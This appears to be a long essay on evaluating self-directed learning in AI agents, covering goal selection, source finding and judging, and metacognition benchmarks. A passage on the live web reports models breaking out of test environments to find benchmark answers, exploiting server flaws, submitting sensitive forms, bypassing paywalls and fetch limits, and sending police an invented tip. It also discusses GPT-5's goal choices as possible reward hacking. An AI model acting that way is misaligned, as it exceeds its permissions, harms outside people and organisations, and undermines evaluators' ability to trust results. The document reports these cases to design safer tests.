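Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, gave the 2024 potion game to five language models. The game has six potions, each with a fixed recipe that the player has to discover. A recipe consists of two or four ingredients in the right order, and some recipes build on others. The game has three parts:

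1. In 12 practice trials, the game assigns each potion twice.
2. In 144 free trials, the player picks a potion, chooses ingredients, and sees whether the flask fills.
3. In a surprise test, the player makes each potion four times without feedback. The test also includes two new potions, whose recipes the player could work out from the others.

Nobody asked the players to learn all the recipes, and the 175 students got no extra pay or course credit for doing so. The models played a text version, 50 times each. Every prompt included the results of all earlier trials, so the models didn't have to remember them. Four of the models were general-purpose. The fifth, Centaur, is a model that its developers trained on psychology experiments to predict human behaviour. The averages were as follows:

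| | People | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen3 32B | Centaur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct in free trials | 40% | 70% | 87% | 7% | 68% | 26% |
| Correct in test, same potions | 64% | 99% | 22% | 16% | 19% | 17% |
| Correct in test, new potions | 15% | 9% | 4% | 6% | 10% | 4% |
| Chose the same potion as last time | 54% | 53% | 93% | 93% | 94% | 35% |
| Chose a two-ingredient potion | 61% | 62% | 93% | 62% | 88% | 63% |
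| Entropy of choices | 1.67 | 1.51 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 1.41 |

GPT-5 did much better than people in the free trials but much worse in the test. In a typical run, it found the recipe for one easy potion and kept making it, which gave it a nearly perfect record while it was choosing the potions. The test then required all six, and a player who knows one recipe out of six scores 17%, which was GPT-5's median.

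A player who wants to learn all six recipes has to accept some failures. A two-ingredient recipe has 12 possible sequences and a four-ingredient recipe has 24. Someone who never repeats a mistake, but doesn't notice how the recipes are connected, will fail about 34 times on average in the free trials before finding them all. If they then make only potions they know, they will get about 76% of the free trials right. GPT-5's 87% was therefore a bad sign. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 70% is close to what an efficient explorer would get, and Gemini later scored 99% in the test.

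Gemini was the exception because it spread its choices over the potions and kept going until it had solved them all. It repeated its previous choice about as often as people did, and it was the only model that often cycled through the potions in a regular order, as people do. The experiment doesn't explain why Gemini behaved this way and GPT-5 didn't. Gemini had learned the recipes without working out what followed from them, and it did no better than guessing on the new potions, where a random answer is right about 8% of the time.

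The preference for easy goals needs a baseline too. Four of the six potions are easy ones with two ingredients, so a player who picks at random will choose an easy potion 67% of the time. People chose them slightly less often than that, while GPT-5 and Qwen3 strongly preferred them. Claude Sonnet 4.5's favourite potion in every run was the first one on the list, which was easy in some versions of the game and hard in others. A tester who compared only averages would have missed this, because Claude's average of 62% was close to the human average.

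### Measuring the spread of choices

The last row of the table measures how evenly a player spreads their choices. If *p*ᵢ is the share of free trials spent on potion *i*, the entropy is

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ

Entropy ranges from 0, for a player who always picks the same potion, to ln 6, or 1.79, for a player who picks all six equally often. A player who uses half the trials on one potion and a tenth on each of the other five has an entropy of 1.50, with 0.5 × ln 2 = 0.35 from the favourite and 5 × 0.1 × ln 10 = 1.15 from the others. The human average of 1.67 is therefore fairly close to an even spread. GPT-5's average of 0.12 is about the entropy of a player who picks one potion in 140 trials and another in four.

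Entropy is useful for detecting an agent that is stuck, but a high value doesn't show that the agent chooses well. A player who picks at random gets close to the maximum. Centaur scored 17% in the test, even though its entropy was nearly as high as Gemini's. The measure also ignores order, so it can't distinguish a player who masters one potion before starting the next from one who switches constantly. A low value is sometimes right, since an agent that has to answer a month of letters in Portuguese should probably spend most of its time on Portuguese.

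### Likeness to people as a standard

Molinaro and colleagues wanted to know whether language models can stand in for people, so they checked whether each model's scores matched the human ones. By that standard, Gemini's 99% in the test and GPT-5's 22% both count as differences from people. But for someone testing whether an agent can direct its own learning, Gemini's score is a success and GPT-5's is a failure. The researchers say that matching human goal selection isn't always desirable.

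Human choices aren't an especially high standard for judging an agent's learning goals. Karpicke (2009) found that students who controlled their own study often dropped an item once they could recall it, and remembered less later as a result. *Building momentum* (Aenugu and O'Doherty, 2025) found that people favoured goals they had already made progress on, and did worse than an agent optimised for the task.

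A second game in the 2026 study shows that an agent can share a human bias without performing as well as people. Players filled fishing nets with one kind of animal at a time, and lost the contents of a net if they switched to another kind. People tend to stick with their first choice for too long in this game. Qwen3 stuck with its choices about as long as people did, but filled an average of 34 nets, compared with 39 for people, partly because it made worse choices when it switched. Gemini was similar to people in both persistence and nets filled, but the human data were public and may have been in its training data.

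It is also unclear whether GPT-5 made a mistake in the potion game. Molinaro and colleagues call its behaviour *reward hacking*, meaning that it exploited a known solution to get positive feedback, but that seems too harsh. The prompt included the rules and a question about which potion the model would like to create, but no instruction to learn all the recipes and no warning of a test. Filling the flask every time was therefore a reasonable aim. In the 2024 analysis, a group of eight students also kept making a few potions they knew, and their scores fell from 67% in the free trials to 46% in the test.

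The experiment therefore measured what the models tend to do more than what they can do. To also measure ability, a tester could tell half the copies of a model that they will be tested on all six potions. If the warned copies of GPT-5 then explored all six, that would show that the model can choose sensible goals but tends not to without a reason. No variation in the study included such a warning.

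The settings may also have held some models back. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning effort. When the researchers asked it to reason step by step in up to 100 words before each choice, its score in the free trials rose to 99%, but its test score rose to only 32%. Its entropy fell to 0.04, meaning it made the same potion even more consistently. The same instruction helped Qwen3 more, raising its test score from 19% to 38%. GPT-5 might still do better at a high-effort setting, which would give it more time to think than 100 words of reasoning.

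The four general-purpose models date from 2025, and later ones may choose differently. The researchers tried one newer model, GPT-5.4, on the website that people had used, with medium reasoning effort. It scored 27% in the free trials and 18% in the test, and often repeated ingredients that had already failed. The difficulty of operating a website may explain some of this. For most models, the other results changed little when the researchers replaced the potions with acrobatic moves or nonsense words, or told the model to act like a student in a psychology study.

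### A score based on later gain

A tester can measure how much an agent's choices help it learn, instead of whether it chooses as people do. This requires comparing its choices with other ways of choosing. In a 1972 experiment that Metcalfe and Kornell describe, Richard Atkinson taught people German vocabulary in several ways. Some people studied words that a computer picked at random, and others chose their own. For a third group, a program tracked each person's answers and gave priority to words they had partly learned. People who chose their own words did 53% better than those given random words, and people in the third group did 108% better.

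The same comparison gives a simple score for an agent's choice of goals:

choice score = (*G*own − *G*random) / (*G*reference − *G*random)

Each *G* is a learning gain. *G*own comes from goals the agent chose, *G*random from goals picked at random, and *G*reference from goals picked by an expert or a good algorithm. A score of 0 means the agent chose no better than chance, and a score of 1 means it chose as well as the reference. Atkinson's learners would get 53/108, or 0.49. Metcalfe and Kornell think these learners could have done better, because Atkinson had told them to study words they didn't know, and they may not have felt free to concentrate on the nearly learned ones.

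The tester can start three sets of copies from the same saved state and give them the same budget. The sets differ only in who picks the goals, so any difference in gain comes from those choices or from chance variation between runs. The final test has to cover the whole pool of goals, including those the agent ignored. Otherwise GPT-5 would get a full score for its one potion. The test should also include delayed and transfer tasks, since useful goals help the agent later.

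The score depends heavily on the pool. If 80% of the goals are impossible, as in MAGELLAN's game, random choice does terribly and almost any sensible agent looks good. If all the goals are about equally worthwhile, the two gains in the denominator are nearly the same and the score is mostly noise. A tester could build a pool of 20 goals from four kinds:

- five that the agent has already mastered;
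- five that are impossible;
- five that it can learn but that help with nothing else;
- five that make later tasks easier.

An agent choosing at random would spend about a quarter of its attempts on each kind. The traces show where a weak agent goes wrong. One that keeps practising what it already knows probably has a different problem from one that keeps trying impossible tasks. The test includes the third kind because learning progress alone can't distinguish it from the fourth.

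### Goals that nobody listed

An agent at help level 0 has to come up with its own goals rather than choose from a pool of 20. Some developers ask a language model to propose interesting tasks, assuming it has learned from its training data what people find interesting. Voyager, an early example, asked GPT-4 for its next task. Molinaro and colleagues point out that nobody had properly checked this assumption against people's choices, and their results give some reason to doubt it.

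*Building Self-Evolving Agents via Experience-Driven Lifelong Learning* (Cai, Hao et al., 2025) introduces StuLife, a benchmark that gives agents more freedom. It simulates a student's time at university, with lectures, course registration, library bookings, clubs and exams. An agent's early actions affect what happens later. Cai and colleagues expect agents to set personal objectives, keep track of time and act without being told to. The best model, GPT-5, scored 17.9 out of 100. The researchers attribute the poor results to weak long-term memory and a lack of initiative.

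StuLife is a better test of initiative than of choosing what to learn. The university decides most of what a student should study, and remembering to turn up for an exam mainly takes organisation. The headline score combines memory, skills and initiative, so it can't show whether an agent forgot its plan or never made one. Cai and colleagues report that prompts encouraging the agent to be proactive can improve performance. A tester could use such a prompt as a diagnostic, because if a reminder fixes most of the problem, the agent was able to act on its own but didn't.

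A tester can score the goals an agent invents by how well the agent does on later work. The tester gives the agent a sample of that work, such as the month of Portuguese letters, and lets it choose what to study before it does new work of the same kind. For the reference, an expert reads the same letters and chooses what another copy of the agent studies.

Random choice is harder to define when the agent has no list to choose from. One solution is to swap goals between copies of the agent. Suppose one copy receives the letters, another receives a folder of damaged sensor files, and each chooses something to study. A third copy then studies the subject chosen for the sensor files and answers the letters. If it does as well as the copy that chose its subject after reading the letters, the choice of subject made no difference to the work. If the first two copies chose the same subject, the agent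 probably wasn't responding to what it needed to learn.

The letters already hint at a goal, but the agent still has to work out whether it lacks vocabulary, knowledge of the company's products or a sense of how formal to be. If the agent had no work to prepare for, the tester could measure whether a goal was within reach and not yet mastered, but would have only an opinion about whether it was useful.

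## Testing whether the agent finds and judges sources

An agent that has chosen a goal still needs something to learn from, and only help levels 1 and 0 test whether it can find its own sources. Suppose it is learning the company's invented file format, and its program keeps printing the wrong dates. To fix this, the agent has to do four things:

- *Notice* that it doesn't know how the format stores dates.
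- *Find* a page that explains it.
- *Judge* whether to trust the page, which might be a forum post about an older version.
- *Use* the page, by changing the program to match it.

If the agent fails at any of these four acts, the dates stay wrong, so the result alone doesn't show where it failed. Research on people covers all four, though unevenly.

### Noticing a gap and looking for help

Educational psychologists study noticing a gap mainly as part of *help-seeking*, which means recognising that you need help and getting it. Borchers and colleagues cite work on tutoring software in which students who sought help more effectively also learned more. This doesn't show that asking caused the learning, because better students may be better at asking. The software offers hints on request, so a student who notices a gap doesn't have to work out where to look.

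An agent needs some way to tell which of its beliefs to check. Chong, Ohsaki and Ng (2025), in *The Silent Scholar Problem*, propose a rule for this. The agent keeps a tally for each belief, with *α* for the evidence in favour and *β* for the evidence against, and seeks outside feedback where its uncertainty is greatest:

uncertainty = *αβ* / ((*α* + *β*)² (*α* + *β* + 1))

With five observations for a belief and five against, the uncertainty is 25/1100, or 0.023. With nine against one, it is 9/1100, or 0.008, so the agent should ask about the evenly balanced belief. Old evidence gradually loses weight, so the agent returns to beliefs it hasn't checked for a while. In simulations, this rule did better than asking at random. But it covers only beliefs the agent has already listed. An agent that has never wondered whether the dates include a time zone has no tally for time zones, and such gaps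 are the hardest to notice.

People who know they need a source often rely on the search engine's ranking to choose one. In *Lateral Reading*, Wineburg and McGrew (2017) describe a study of more than a hundred college students, most of whom treated a high Google ranking as a sign of reliability. In another study, undergraduates clicked on high-ranked pages even when the extracts under the links showed that a lower-ranked page was more relevant. Professional fact-checkers spend longer looking at the list of results before opening anything, according to the education organisation Digital Promise, which calls this habit "click restraint".

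### Fact-checkers, historians and students

To study how people judge sources, Wineburg and McGrew watched 10 fact-checkers, 10 historians and 25 first-year students at Stanford evaluate live websites while thinking aloud. The participants could leave a site and search for anything they liked.

In one task, participants compared articles about bullying from two organisations of American children's doctors. The American Academy of Pediatrics has 64,000 members. The American College of Pediatricians has a few hundred, and split from the Academy in 2002 over adoption by same-sex couples. Participants got two points for an accurate, well-founded description of each organisation, one for a vague description and none for a wrong one. Another task used a website about the minimum wage that presented itself as the work of a nonpartisan research institute. A public relations firm that lobbies for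 restaurants and hotels had created both the site and the institute. Participants could score from 0 to 4, and had to identify the firm to get 4.

| | Fact-checkers | Historians | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score on the College's site (0–2) | 2.0 | 0.7 | 0.16 |
| Average score on the Academy's site (0–2) | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Time before leaving the College's first page | 32 s | 88 s | 100 s |
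| Average score on the minimum wage site (0–4) | 3.3 | 1.3 | 0.52 |
| Identified the public relations firm, some after a prompt | 100% | 60% | 40% |

The times include only people who left the page, and nine students never did. Fifteen of the 25 students thought the College was the more reliable of the two organisations. Half of the historians wouldn't choose between them.

The fact-checkers did better because they read *laterally*. They glanced at a page, then opened new tabs to find out who was behind it, and often read the page only afterwards. One spent eight seconds on the College's page before searching for its name. Most of the historians and students read *vertically*, staying on the site and judging it by what they found there. Seven historians mentioned the article's reference list as a reason to trust it, and students liked its layout and official-looking logo.

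A reader who wants to check a source must also be able to search well. One historian tried to look up the minimum wage site, but split its name into two words and got a page of results from the organisation she was investigating. She gave up and went back to reading the site. A tester who saw only her conclusion would probably blame her judgement.

The fact-checkers visited an average of six sites before reaching a conclusion about the minimum wage site, so they were also reading across several documents. Historians do this in archives, where they ask who wrote a document and why. Wineburg and McGrew cite a comparison in which mathematicians deliberately ignored a paper's author because the name couldn't help them follow the argument. An agent can sometimes ignore the author too. If it can test a checksum rule on a hundred sample files, it hardly matters who wrote the rule. It has to judge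 the source when it can't test the claim, so a tester should include some claims the agent can't test.

The study was small, and the fact-checkers were doing something close to their ordinary work. Wineburg told Stanford University (2017) that the sample was "the opposite of a random sample", since he had expected all three groups to be good at this. The gap is still very large, and lateral reading can be taught. The similarly titled *Lateral reading* (2021) cites several trials in which school and college students became better at evaluating websites after learning the fact-checkers' methods. An agent might improve in the same way if its instructions told it to look up who runs each site. The harness would then supply part of the judgement, and the tester should report this next to the help level.

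### Betty's Brain

Whether a learner has used a source is harder to see than whether they have opened it. Researchers at Vanderbilt University have studied this with Betty's Brain, a program that teaches science to middle-school pupils by having them teach a simulated student named Betty. *From Design to Implementation to Practice a Learning by Teaching System* (Biswas, Segedy and Bunchongchit, 2015) describes the program. A pupil reads short pages about a topic such as climate change and builds a causal map, a diagram in which arrows show what increases or decreases what. Betty answers questions using only this map. If the pupil has drawn the right arrows, Betty can work out that more deforestation means more trapped heat. The pupil can ask Betty questions or have her take a quiz, and another simulated character, Mr Davis, marks it. Clicking on a quiz question shows the arrows Betty used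 to answer it, so the pupil can track down mistakes.

Other people choose the topic and write the pages, so this is self-regulated rather than self-directed learning. But pupils have to decide what to read, when to edit the map and when to set a quiz. In one class of 40, 16 pupils taught Betty a correct or nearly correct map, six made some progress and 18 made very little. Video from another study showed that pupils ignored 77% of the advice Betty and Mr Davis gave them. Many also couldn't find the causal relation in a paragraph, so opening the right page didn't help them much.

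### Coherence analysis

Segedy, Kinnebrew and Biswas (2015), in *Using Coherence Analysis to Characterize Self-Regulated Learning Behaviours in Open-Ended Learning Environments*, developed a way to measure whether pupils act on what they read. It goes roughly like this:

1. Work out which edits to the map each page or quiz result would justify.
2. Log everything the pupil opens and every edit. Ignore pages that the pupil viewed for less than ten seconds and quiz results viewed for less than two.
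3. For each edit, look back over the previous five minutes. If the pupil viewed something that justifies the edit, the edit is *supported*. Otherwise it is unsupported, and the researchers assume that the pupil was guessing.
4. Look at the time the pupil spent viewing useful information, and calculate how much of it led to a supported edit within five minutes.

Biswas and colleagues report a study in which 98 pupils were sorted into groups by these and similar measures. In two groups of 24 pupils, only about 29% of edits were unsupported. One of these groups acted on useful information 82% of the time and learned more science than any other group. The other did so 59% of the time and learned no more than the pupils who often guessed. The share of supported edits is therefore not enough by itself, since a learner can get a high share by making a few careful edits and ignoring most of what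 they read.

Unsupported edits aren't always guesses, because a pupil may already know the fact. The researchers reply that pupils new to a subject should check what they think they know before teaching it to Betty. Prior knowledge is a much bigger problem with language models, which is another reason to test them on invented material.

For an agent, the notes it keeps on the file format can take the place of the map. Here is an invented log of twenty minutes' work:

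| Time | What the agent does | Is the edit supported? |
|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | Opens the page on headers | |
| 9:02 | Writes that the header is 12 bytes long | Yes, by the page on headers |
| 9:03 | Writes that dates are days since 1 January 1970 | No, it has opened nothing about dates |
| 9:05 | Opens the page on checksums | |
| 9:06 | Writes that the checksum covers the whole file | No, the page gives a different rule |
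| 9:08 | Tries its notes on ten sample files, and every checksum is wrong | |
| 9:09 | Corrects the note: the checksum leaves out the header | Yes, by the page on checksums |
| 9:10 | Opens the page on compression | |
| 9:12 | Opens the page on encryption | |
| 9:18 | Writes how to recognise a compressed file | Only by a page it opened eight minutes ago |
| 9:19 | Opens the page on text fields | |
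| 9:20 | Writes that text fields end with a zero | Yes, by the page on text fields |

Three of the agent's six edits (50%) are supported under the five-minute limit. That limit is meant for children, who forget what they have read. For an agent, it makes more sense to check whether the page was still in the context. If it was, the edit at 9:18 is also supported, and the share rises to four out of six (67%). The agent used four of the five pages it opened, all except the one on encryption.

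The two remaining edits failed for different reasons. At 9:03, the agent didn't notice that it was missing information and filled in a starting date that many computer systems use. At 9:06, it had the right page but misread it. A tester should count guesses and misreadings separately, because noticing missing information and reading a source correctly are different acts.

An agent can also open the whole manual at once, which would make every correct edit look supported. Splitting the manual into short pages helps, but changing the page is a more direct check. The tester replaces "12 bytes" with "20 bytes" and runs a copy of the agent from its state at 9:00. If the copy writes 20, it is using the page, but if it still writes 12, it got the number from somewhere else.

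However, coherence analysis doesn't measure how well the agent judges sources. If the page on checksums is wrong, an agent that copies it still gets credit for a supported edit.

### Building a frozen library

To score all four acts, the tester needs to know what every page contains and whether it is true. A frozen library, which is a fixed collection of pages with its own search program, makes this possible. It also makes scores reproducible and comparable, according to *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026). On the live web, two agents tested a month apart may get different search results.

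The tester can then plant problems for the agent to deal with. For each rule of the file format, the library might contain the following:

| Act | What the tester plants | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | A gap in the official manual | The agent searches for the rule, or records that it doesn't know it |
| Finding | A page elsewhere that explains the rule in different words | The agent opens that page |
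| Judging | Another page with an error, or a rule from an old version | After opening both pages, the agent adopts the right rule |
| Using | Sample files that depend on the rule | The agent's program reads them correctly |

Some gaps should have no answer in the library, so that the agent has to ask an expert or admit that it doesn't know. The agent also needs some evidence for telling good pages from bad ones, such as dates, corrections, or a page about who runs the forum. Without that evidence, the test measures luck. Wineburg and McGrew's results suggest giving some of the wrong pages an abstract and a long list of references, and making some of the right ones look unprofessional, so that an agent that judges by appearance does badly.

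Each act should be scored only on the rules where the earlier acts succeeded. Suppose there are 20 rules. The agent notices that it is missing 16 of them, finds the right page for 12 of those, adopts the right rule for 9 and uses 8 correctly. Its success rates are 80%, 75%, 75% and 89%, which multiply to an overall rate of 40%, or 8 out of 20. Scoring judgement out of all 20 rules would give 45% and make the agent's judgement look much worse than it is. But 9 out of 12 is weak evidence of good judgement if there are only two pages to choose between, because random choice would do at least that well about 7% of the time. The test needs more rules, or more wrong pages for each rule.

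### Using the live web

A library that one person designed is tidier than the web, even if it contains planted errors. On the live web, an agent has to cope with advertising, dead links, paywalls and thousands of pages that copy each other. The tester usually can't tell which of these pages are wrong, and some may contain the test's answers. Cutting off the web doesn't fully prevent leaks. Willison (2026) describes an OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment to look for a benchmark's solutions.

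An agent on the live web can also do harm. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, describes four kinds of behaviour by its Claude models on real systems:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server;
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website;
- working around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee;
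- using link-shortening services to get around limits in the tool that fetched pages for it.

Some of the cases involved websites run by US government agencies. Rijo's *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (2026) reports that in one of them, Claude sent the police an invented tip. Anthropic says the effects were minimal, but it suspended live web access for its internal evaluations, according to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026). The results were more serious in a security test by the UK's AI Security Institute, which had deliberately allowed internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of the 43 runs.

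The last two behaviours on the list are ways of finding a source, so a tester who counts only the useful pages an agent reaches will reward it for getting past a paywall without paying. The library should include a few locked pages and a legitimate way to get the information on them. Breaking in should count as a failure even if the agent learns the right rule.

The library is the better place for the main test. The tester can then do a few runs on the live web with a person watching, using a connection that can fetch pages but can't submit forms or log in. These limits have to be outside the agent's control, and the link-shortening cases suggest that the tester should try to get around them before the agent does. If the tester saves a copy of every page the agent opens, other people can check the scoring later.

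### What benchmarks of research agents measure

Several companies sell *deep research agents*, which search the web and write a report with citations. Of existing tests, the benchmarks for these agents come closest to testing the four acts. Some, such as DeepResearchGym, use a frozen collection, while others, such as LiveResearchBench, use the live web (*DEER*, 2025).

The benchmarks also differ in what they count as success. In search benchmarks such as BrowseComp, the agent succeeds if its short answer matches the reference answer (*Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, 2026). This mostly tests whether the agent can find information, though it could also remember the answer or get it from a bad source. DeepResearch Bench instead scores whole reports on qualities such as coverage, insight and readability, and scores their citations separately.

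Checking an agent's citations tests how well it uses the sources it finds, and the citations often don't support the agent's claims. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models write reports answering 130 research questions. For each cited sentence, they checked whether the link worked, whether the page was about the same topic, and whether it supported the facts in the sentence. All of GPT-5.4's links worked and 94% led to relevant pages, but only 48% of its citations supported the facts. On that last measure, Claude Opus 4.5 did best at 77%, and GPT-5 Mini scored 39%.

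More searching made the models' citations less likely to support their claims. Onweller and colleagues limited two models to between 2 and 150 *tool calls*, meaning actions such as running a search. As the limit rose, the share of citations with factual support fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The links remained as good as before. The researchers think the models mix up facts when they have too much material to combine. The models may also make more specific claims after more searching, and these may be harder to support from a single page. Either explanation would be a problem for an agent that reads for a week and relies on its notes.

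The scoring method probably makes the models look somewhat worse than they are. A citation at the end of a passage counts for all the uncited sentences before it, so a model can lose marks for a sentence it never meant to attribute to the source. A language model checked the citations, although people reviewed 50 to 100 of its judgements. Newer models may also do better. Even so, a reader can't assume that a working link to a relevant page supports the sentence that cites it.

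There is less evidence on how agents judge sources. *How Web Research Agents Interpret User Priorities* (2026) cites a benchmark, DeepHalluBench, whose developers found that agents favoured evidence they met early or repeatedly. This resembles the students' trust in whatever Google listed first. Repetition supports a claim if the sources are independent, but ten websites may have copied one mistake. A tester can measure the effect of repetition by putting a wrong rule on one page of a frozen library, then copying it to five others and checking whether the agent becomes more likely to believe it.

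*DeepWeb-Bench* (2026) comes closer to testing judgement. Most of its questions require several sources, and one of the skills it covers is spotting conflicts between them. The experts who wrote the reference answers also ranked sources by quality and recorded whether independent ones agreed. But an agent can get the right answer without ranking sources, for instance if a good one happens to come up first. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey from August, concludes that no current benchmark checks the whole chain from a claim to its citation, the passage in the source and the reliability of the source. Onweller and colleagues' test checks only as far as the passage, so a model that accurately cites a false page gets full marks.

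These benchmarks don't test whether an agent notices what it needs to find out, because every question states it. An agent that directs its own learning has to notice this without being told. A tester can adapt an existing benchmark by replacing the question with a task that depends on the answer. For example, instead of asking how the format stores dates, the tester asks for a list of files in order of age and checks whether the agent looks up the rule or makes one up.

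## Testing whether the agent can check its own understanding

An agent that has found the right page about dates can still misread it, write a wrong rule in its notes, and rely on that rule for months. Two of the five decisions, when to stop and whether the study worked, depend on the agent finding such mistakes without an answer key. A tester measures this ability by comparing what the agent says it knows with what it gets right.

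### Calibration, sensitivity and judgements of learning

Suppose an agent answers 100 questions about the file format and estimates how likely each answer is to be right. *Calibration* is how closely these estimates match its actual success rate. If the estimates average 80% and 60 answers are right, the agent is overconfident by 20 percentage points. *Sensitivity* is how well the estimates separate right answers from wrong ones, whatever the average estimate is.

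An agent can have good calibration without good sensitivity, or the reverse. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, describe someone who is 100% confident in every right answer and 99% confident in every wrong one, and so has perfect sensitivity but terrible calibration. An agent that gets 60 of 100 answers right and reports 60% confidence in each is well calibrated but has no idea which answers to check. Calibration helps an agent decide whether it has studied enough, and sensitivity helps it decide what to study again.

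A common measure of sensitivity is *AUC2*, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 0.5 if the ratings are random and 1 if every right answer has a higher rating than every wrong one.

A *judgement of learning* is a learner's prediction, made during study, of how they will do on a later test. It is harder than rating an answer one has just given, because the learner has to allow for what they will forget before the test. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025) turns Nelson and Narens's rule for when to stop studying into a calculation for language models. In its example, an agent that wants to score 90% and expects to lose 20% has to reach 0.9 × 1.2, or 108%, during study. Mastery can't exceed 100%, so this agent has to forget less or study again closer to the test. An agent with a frozen model loses material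 when its session ends or when it rewrites its notes, so it should allow for those losses instead.

People are usually overconfident about what they have just studied, like the students who studied until they were sure and then recalled 49%. A page feels easy while it is open, and people take that ease as a sign that they will remember it. Waiting a while before judging helps, as Nelson and Narens suggested. Trying to recall the answer before looking at it also helps, because the result is direct evidence of what they remember.

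Language models also tend to be overconfident, and the survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026) calls the problem systematic. A tester can find out whether a delay or a self-test helps an agent check its own understanding by asking three copies for predictions. One copy still has the manual in its context, one has only its notes in a fresh session, and one has just tested itself.

### What meta-d′ corrects for

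An agent's sensitivity, meaning how well its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, is usually higher when the task is easy for it. This makes it hard to compare two agents' sensitivity. In a test on file formats, for example, the agent that knows more about them may look better at judging its own answers only because the questions are easier for it.

Psychologists correct for this with a measure called *meta-d′*. It builds on *d′* ("d-prime"), which measures how well someone tells two kinds of thing apart:

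*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

The function *z* converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. Suppose an agent sorts damaged files from intact ones. It labels 84% of the damaged files as damaged (hits), along with 16% of the intact ones (false alarms). The two distances are about 1 and −1, so their difference, *d′*, is about 2. A weaker agent with rates of 69% and 31% has a *d′* of about 1.

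The first agent has clearer evidence about each file, so its confidence should be more informative. Meta-d′ is the *d′* that an ideal observer, who uses all the available evidence, would need to produce the agent's confidence ratings. Dividing it by the agent's actual *d′* gives the *M-ratio*, which is 1 for an agent that makes full use of the evidence. If the first agent has a *d′* of 2 and a meta-d′ of 1.4, its M-ratio is 0.7. If the second has a *d′* of 1 and a meta-d′ of 0.9, its M-ratio is 0.9, so it is better at judging what it knows even though it knows less about the files.

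Servajean and Servajean measured this for GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 on three tasks, such as deciding whether a sentence came from speech or writing. The M-ratios ranged from about 0.65 to 0.90, so the models' confidence was informative but not ideal. In one comparison, the choice of measure reversed the result. DeepSeek's AUC2 for judging whether sentences were positive or negative was higher than Mistral's for telling speech from writing, but Mistral's M-ratio was higher.

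Counting how often a model is right about what it knows can be even more misleading. Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 3 Flash trivia questions and, separately, whether it knew the answers, in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*. Its claims matched its results 90.7% of the time. It got 92.7% of the questions right, so its claims would have matched more often if it had said it knew every answer.

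Meta-d′ has drawbacks too. It suits questions with two possible answers and assumes the evidence follows bell curves. Recent work also suggests the M-ratio still depends somewhat on how well people do the task. Servajean and Servajean used at least 10,000 sentences per task, while a tester using an invented file format may have only a few hundred questions. In that case, it is simpler to report AUC2 and compare agents only on questions where their accuracy is similar.

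### The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery

Stated confidence is useful only if it affects what an agent does. Cacioli (2026), in *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, tested this in 20 models with 524 questions in six areas, including learning, attention and social understanding. In five of the areas, the model answers a question and then chooses whether to keep or withdraw the answer. It also chooses whether to bet on being right. The main measure is the *withdraw delta*:

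withdraw delta = share of wrong answers withdrawn − share of right answers withdrawn

Suppose a model gives 40 wrong answers and 60 right ones. If it withdraws 20 of the wrong answers and 6 of the right ones, its delta is 50% minus 10%, or 40 percentage points. A model that withdraws all of its answers or none of them gets 0.

Cacioli found three profiles:

- *Blanket confidence*: five models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, kept nearly all their answers, right or wrong.
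- *Blanket withdrawal*: DeepSeek R1 withdrew between 91% and 99% of its answers in each area, although it had answered every question correctly in four of the five.
- *Selective sensitivity*: eight models withdrew wrong answers more often than right ones, by an average of at least 15 points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest average, 39.4 points.

The other six models, such as GLM-5 with 14.6 points, didn't consistently fit any one profile. A model's accuracy was only weakly correlated with its delta (0.16).

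In the sixth area, the model chooses beforehand whether to answer directly for full credit, take a hint for half credit, or decline for a quarter. Sonnet answered directly on 71 of the 72 questions (98.6%). Cacioli concludes that Sonnet monitors its answers without regulating its behaviour. This would be a serious weakness in a learner, because an agent that recognises its mistakes only after answering won't look for help in time.

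The scoring rules suggest a simpler explanation. Even if a hint guarantees the right answer, taking it raises the expected score only when the model has less than a 50% chance of being right without it. Sonnet scored 0.910, the score it would get from 65 right and six wrong direct answers and one right answer with a hint. Taking hints on those six questions would have earned it at most three more points out of 72. Claude Haiku 4.5, which Cacioli credits with both monitoring and regulating, took hints on 13.9% of the questions and scored 0.803. Sonnet may ask for help more often when a hint loses it fewer points, and a tester can check this by varying the number of points lost. All three models in Servajean and Servajean's study became more cautious about an answer when the prompt described it as risky, so models can respond to stakes.

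A bigger problem is that Cacioli gave each question to each model only once. If a model gets 40 questions wrong and 60 right, a delta of 40 points has a margin of error of about 17 points either way. The margin is larger for strong models because they make few mistakes. Sonnet's delta in one area was 93.0 points, but that figure depends on only two wrong answers out of 88. Its average over the other four areas was about 26 points. Moving the cut-offs between the profiles by five points also reclassifies nine or ten of the 20 models.

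Six of the learning questions were designed to mislead, and 17 of the 20 models got all six wrong while keeping and betting on every answer.

### Guessing instead of admitting ignorance

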